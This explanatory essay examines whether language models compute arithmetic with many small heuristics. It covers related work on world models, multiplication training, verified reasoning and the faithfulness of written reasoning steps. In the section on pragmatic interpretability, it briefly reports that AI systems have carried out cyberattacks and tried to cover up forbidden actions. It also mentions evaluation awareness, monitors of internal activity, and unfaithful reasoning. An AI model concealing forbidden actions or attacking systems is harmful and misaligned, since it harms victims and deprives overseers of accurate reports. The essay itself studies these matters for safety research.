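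Nikankin's failure analysis gives a small example of how counting heuristics can mislead an auditor. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than the sums it got right, so an auditor who counted them would have rated the failures as better covered. The count leaves out how strongly each neuron promotes the right answer, which the labels do not record.

There are signs that this extends beyond arithmetic, though how far is an open question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. In one set of examples, the model had to choose the most useful question to ask a patient. Part of its reasoning followed logical steps, but it also seemed to use many heuristics at once, "some of which appear more clinically sound than others". A model like this can choose the right question partly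 for bad reasons, and those reasons may determine its choice in another case.

Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters. If it found no problem in a model, they would take that as only very modest evidence that the model is safe. Better tools could find what this method misses, but an auditor who could see every heuristic would still have to work out what the heuristics do together.

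Many small rules may also be harder to repair. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to a model's training or architecture. They are less hopeful about later fixes such as activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to shift its behavior. Naganna and colleagues made a repair by copying neuron activity between formats, but it works only if the model has already solved the same problem in another format.

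### Working without a full explanation

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they can expect to explain, and most of that debate rests on evidence other than arithmetic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire takes one of the more hopeful views in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata argues that the many researchers who believe networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons have misread the early evidence. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

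Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers can study neurons directly, as Nikankin and colleagues did, without first untangling them. But most neurons in the arithmetic circuit were legible too, and that did not settle what they compute together. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, reported in January 2026 that it could not fully explain even some tiny models.

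Others have stopped treating a full explanation as the main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) how their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

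Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which means that reading what they write may catch less. So the team is building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, though these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

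Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to them. Explaining one incident is a narrower task than guaranteeing something about every input, and a bag of heuristics interferes with it less. For example, the heuristic labels were enough to pick out neurons that the model needed for a single sum.

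## What the finding says about models' ability to reason

Nikankin and colleagues used arithmetic as "a representative task" for reasoning in general. Others have used the phrase "bag of heuristics" to question whether language models have any coherent picture of the world to reason with. But most of their evidence comes from a board game and a street map, and very little from arithmetic.

### Othello, Manhattan and world models

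A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can use to answer new questions, much as a person can use a map to plan a route that nobody has tried. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says a world model should capture something causal and abstract, not just record associations, and should take little work to use.

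The main test case is OthelloGPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on 20 million random sequences of legal moves in Othello. Players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and each new tile flips the opposing tiles it surrounds. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, but became nearly perfect at naming a legal next move. Li's team could read the board from the network's activity with fairly powerful probes. Mitchell was unimpressed, because a powerful probe can work out the board by itself. Then Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that simple linear probes reach 99.5 percent accuracy if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they changed the encoded board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove this result and failed.

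In mid-2024, a group of students in a training program with Nanda studied how OthelloGPT works out the state of the board. They found many rules that each cover a few squares. One neuron, for example, encodes the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". The rule sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the mistake. The students' best guess was that the network adds up many such rules, although they could not exclude the possibility that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

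Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well but were hard to adapt. A network with such rules could not easily switch to a 10-by-10 board. Mitchell concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in language models, and suggests that their remaining brittleness may come from similar heuristics on a much larger scale. Mitchell thinks people probably use heuristics too, but that our limited memory and speed force us to also form more abstract models.

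Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) claims more broadly that today's generative AI systems appear to learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". Besides Othello, it cites a model that researchers from Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. The model's directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets at random. A system with a consistent street map could have found a way around the blocked streets. The collapse is good evidence that this model had no such map, but weaker evidence about models trained on a large share of all written text.

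Neither commentator relies on the arithmetic paper. Mitchell mentions arithmetic in part of one sentence, where she names no study, and Quanta doesn't mention the paper. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz did cover the paper itself in April 2025.

Nikankin and colleagues think arithmetic is the stronger case. They argue that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every possible result in arithmetic. In Othello, the students counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, so a large enough bag of heuristics could cover them all. Numbers are unlimited, but every answer in the arithmetic experiments was a single token, and 47 perfectly reliable rules would cover every result from 0 to 1,000. The argument is therefore stronger for arithmetic as a whole than for the sums the researchers tested.

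The number of layers also limits what these networks could do instead of using heuristics. An Othello game can last 60 moves, and the effect of each move depends on the ones before it. OthelloGPT has eight layers, so it cannot replay a long game move by move before predicting the next move. Applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best that a network of this depth can do.

Even so, a network can do more in a single pass than apply local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that it represents good moves later in the game and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. Heuristics therefore don't fully explain how Leela plays, although Mitchell had suggested that they might also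 explain how networks learn chess.

### Whether different training would help

Nikankin and colleagues call for changes to training and architecture partly because heuristics built up gradually in Pythia-6.9B during training. They examined 13 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps, to see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model also used a separate algorithm for arithmetic. At each checkpoint, they took 50 problems per operator that the model solved and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the problem. A separate algorithm should have kept the answers correct, but accuracy fell sharply at every checkpoint, much more than when they switched off random heuristic neurons. On their project page, they call another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

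That is reasonable evidence about Pythia, but little evidence about whether the same kind of training could produce an algorithm in a better model. Even the final Pythia model gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong, and the researchers tested only problems that it solved. They also started at step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance by Pythia's standards, so they would have missed anything that appeared and disappeared before then. Because they did not try another training method, they could not separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

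In the University of Chicago study *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer networks from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on problems and answers, a network got about 81 percent of the individual digits right but less than 1 percent of the complete products. A 12-layer network did no better.

They trained an identical two-layer network with a method called implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. For 12 × 34, the training text at first included the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each round of training, they removed a few more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network had to compute the missing steps internally, and after training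 it solved all 1,000 test problems.

Bai and colleagues then looked for the running total that long multiplication needs. Numbering the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, the total for column k is

tₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₖb₀ + (carry from column k − 1)

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 48 × 39, the totals are 72, 67 and 18, which give 1,872.

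Probes could read these totals much more accurately from the successful network than from the ordinary one. In the successful network's first layer, each attention head combined a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stored the result at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collected the pairs needed to compute the next digit. The network represented digits with the same kind of waves that other researchers had found in language models doing addition, while the ordinary network showed no obvious pattern.

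The ordinary network quickly learned the digits at both ends of the product, then got stuck on the middle ones. This fits Nikankin's suspicion that models settle on simple strategies early, and it supports the call for different training. It gives less support to the call for new architectures, because the same architecture failed with one training method and succeeded with another. Ordinary training can also work. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 percent on multiplication after fine-tuning.

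The successful methods required the researchers to know the right procedure in advance, because they had to supply either the written steps or, in the variant that reached 99 percent, the running totals. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the totals is a fix specific to this task, and no one can write out the correct intermediate totals for reasoning in general.

Architecture may matter more when numbers are longer than those in training. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbors. The network learned from numbers of two to six binary digits and then made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned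 the single update perfectly but failed when it had to repeat that update on larger grids. Much of the multiplication is already done in Wei's layout, since the digit products are in place and only the shifting and carrying remain. But the result shows how much easier multiplication becomes when a network can apply one small step many times.

### Answers in one step and answers in many

The arithmetic study covers only answers given in a single step, by models released from 2021 (GPT-J) to 2024 (Llama 3). Current models usually write out intermediate steps and can use a computer program to do a calculation. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so the same layers run thousands of times during a long solution. Rules that are reliable only for small steps can then contribute to a large calculation.

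Mathematics now offers a much harder test of reasoning than three-digit sums. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

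The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein, who ran independent checks at the University of Waterloo, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

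This refutes the claim that AI models cannot reason, at least if reasoning is judged by its results. Claude could not have recalled a proof that nobody had found, and text that merely sounded like mathematics would not have passed the checkers. The proof is also evidence against the view that models fail in sufficiently new situations, but only for a field in which a computer can check the work. It does not show whether Claude could find a way around a blocked street in Manhattan.

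The proof also doesn't change the arithmetic finding. Lean checks only whether each step follows, so the 17 million lines don't show how Claude would subtract 68 from 226 in one pass. Claude might still use range and remainder rules. The evidence from 2025 gives no reason to assume that this kind of arithmetic has become exact. Leading models still made mistakes in long additions when they could write only the answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with a last digit.

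Unreliable parts and a reliable result are compatible because of the checking. Suppose that a model finds a valid next step in a proof with probability p on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker rejects every invalid one. The chance of at least one valid step in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at a proof step has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed 99.4 percent of the time. More attempts therefore help when a checker can identify the correct ones, whereas each extra step in a long, unchecked addition is another chance for an error to spoil the answer. Real proof attempts are not independent, and a model also has to choose steps that lead toward a proof, which takes more than luck. But imprecise rules inside a single pass don't show that a system with many passes and a checker will be imprecise too.

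### Looking inside written reasoning

Whether the heuristics finding extends to written reasoning is a separate question. At a talk on December 12, 2025, a listener asked Nikankin how the observations would carry over to models that reason in writing, according to a chat log that Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, posted online. The listener suspected that some heuristics might appear as steps in the text rather than inside the network, and that the neurons would then behave very differently. Another listener asked how well the heuristics predict which calculations a model will get wrong. The log includes the questions but not Nikankin's answers. The second question is partly answered by the original failure analysis, in which counting the matching neurons did not identify the failures.

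Four months later, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) published *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, a study of which steps of a written solution a model needs and whether its internal activity distinguishes those steps from the rest. They tested five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with written reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it.

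The researchers split each solution into steps of about a sentence. They removed steps that gave away the answer on their own, and cut the solution off at the point where it was already sufficient. Then they tried to delete the remaining steps one at a time. A deletion stood if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and if the shortened text was still something the model might plausibly write. They measured the second condition with perplexity (PPL), which is higher the more a text surprises the model:

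attainability = 1 − [PPL(kept steps) − PPL(full solution)] / [PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full solution)]

If the perplexity were 2 for the full solution, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the kept steps, the attainability would be 0.8, the minimum they accepted. Without this condition, the shortest sufficient "reasoning" would just state the answer.

The order of deletion affects how many steps remain, so they compared three orders. The first started with the steps that had the least influence on later text, calculated from the model's internals. The second followed a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, and the third was random. The order based on influence left between 18 and 31 percent of the steps on average, depending on the model and the problem set. It left fewer steps than the random order in nine of ten comparisons, though only by about two to four percentage points.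 Gemini's ranking left 31 to 43 percent, more than the random order every time.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activity to tell necessary steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini was right at most 60 percent of the time, even when given the preceding text. Gemini wasn't trained for the task, but classifiers trained on the text with the same labels also did worse than the probes. The labels came from the influence scores and so might favor a method that looks inside the model, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

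A probe has access only to a step and what came before it, so the model's activity carries information about a step's importance before the model writes the steps that depend on it. Probes trained on one model's activity also predicted which steps mattered in another model's solutions. Simple features of the text, such as a step's length or position, explained much less.

The models usually fail without their written steps, but a reader can't easily tell which steps matter. Nikankin and colleagues regard this as a form of unfaithfulness, in which steps that look significant turn out to be unnecessary. Claude showed a similar mismatch on a smaller scale when it described carrying a 1 that it never carried.

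The study did not identify the mechanism that produces the steps. The signal for importance was spread across many layers, and standard tools for interpreting the probes found nothing. An attempt to sort the necessary steps by function was also inconclusive. Unlike the arithmetic study, this study produced no catalog of neurons and rules, so it cannot show whether a model chooses its next step with a general procedure or with another bag of heuristics.
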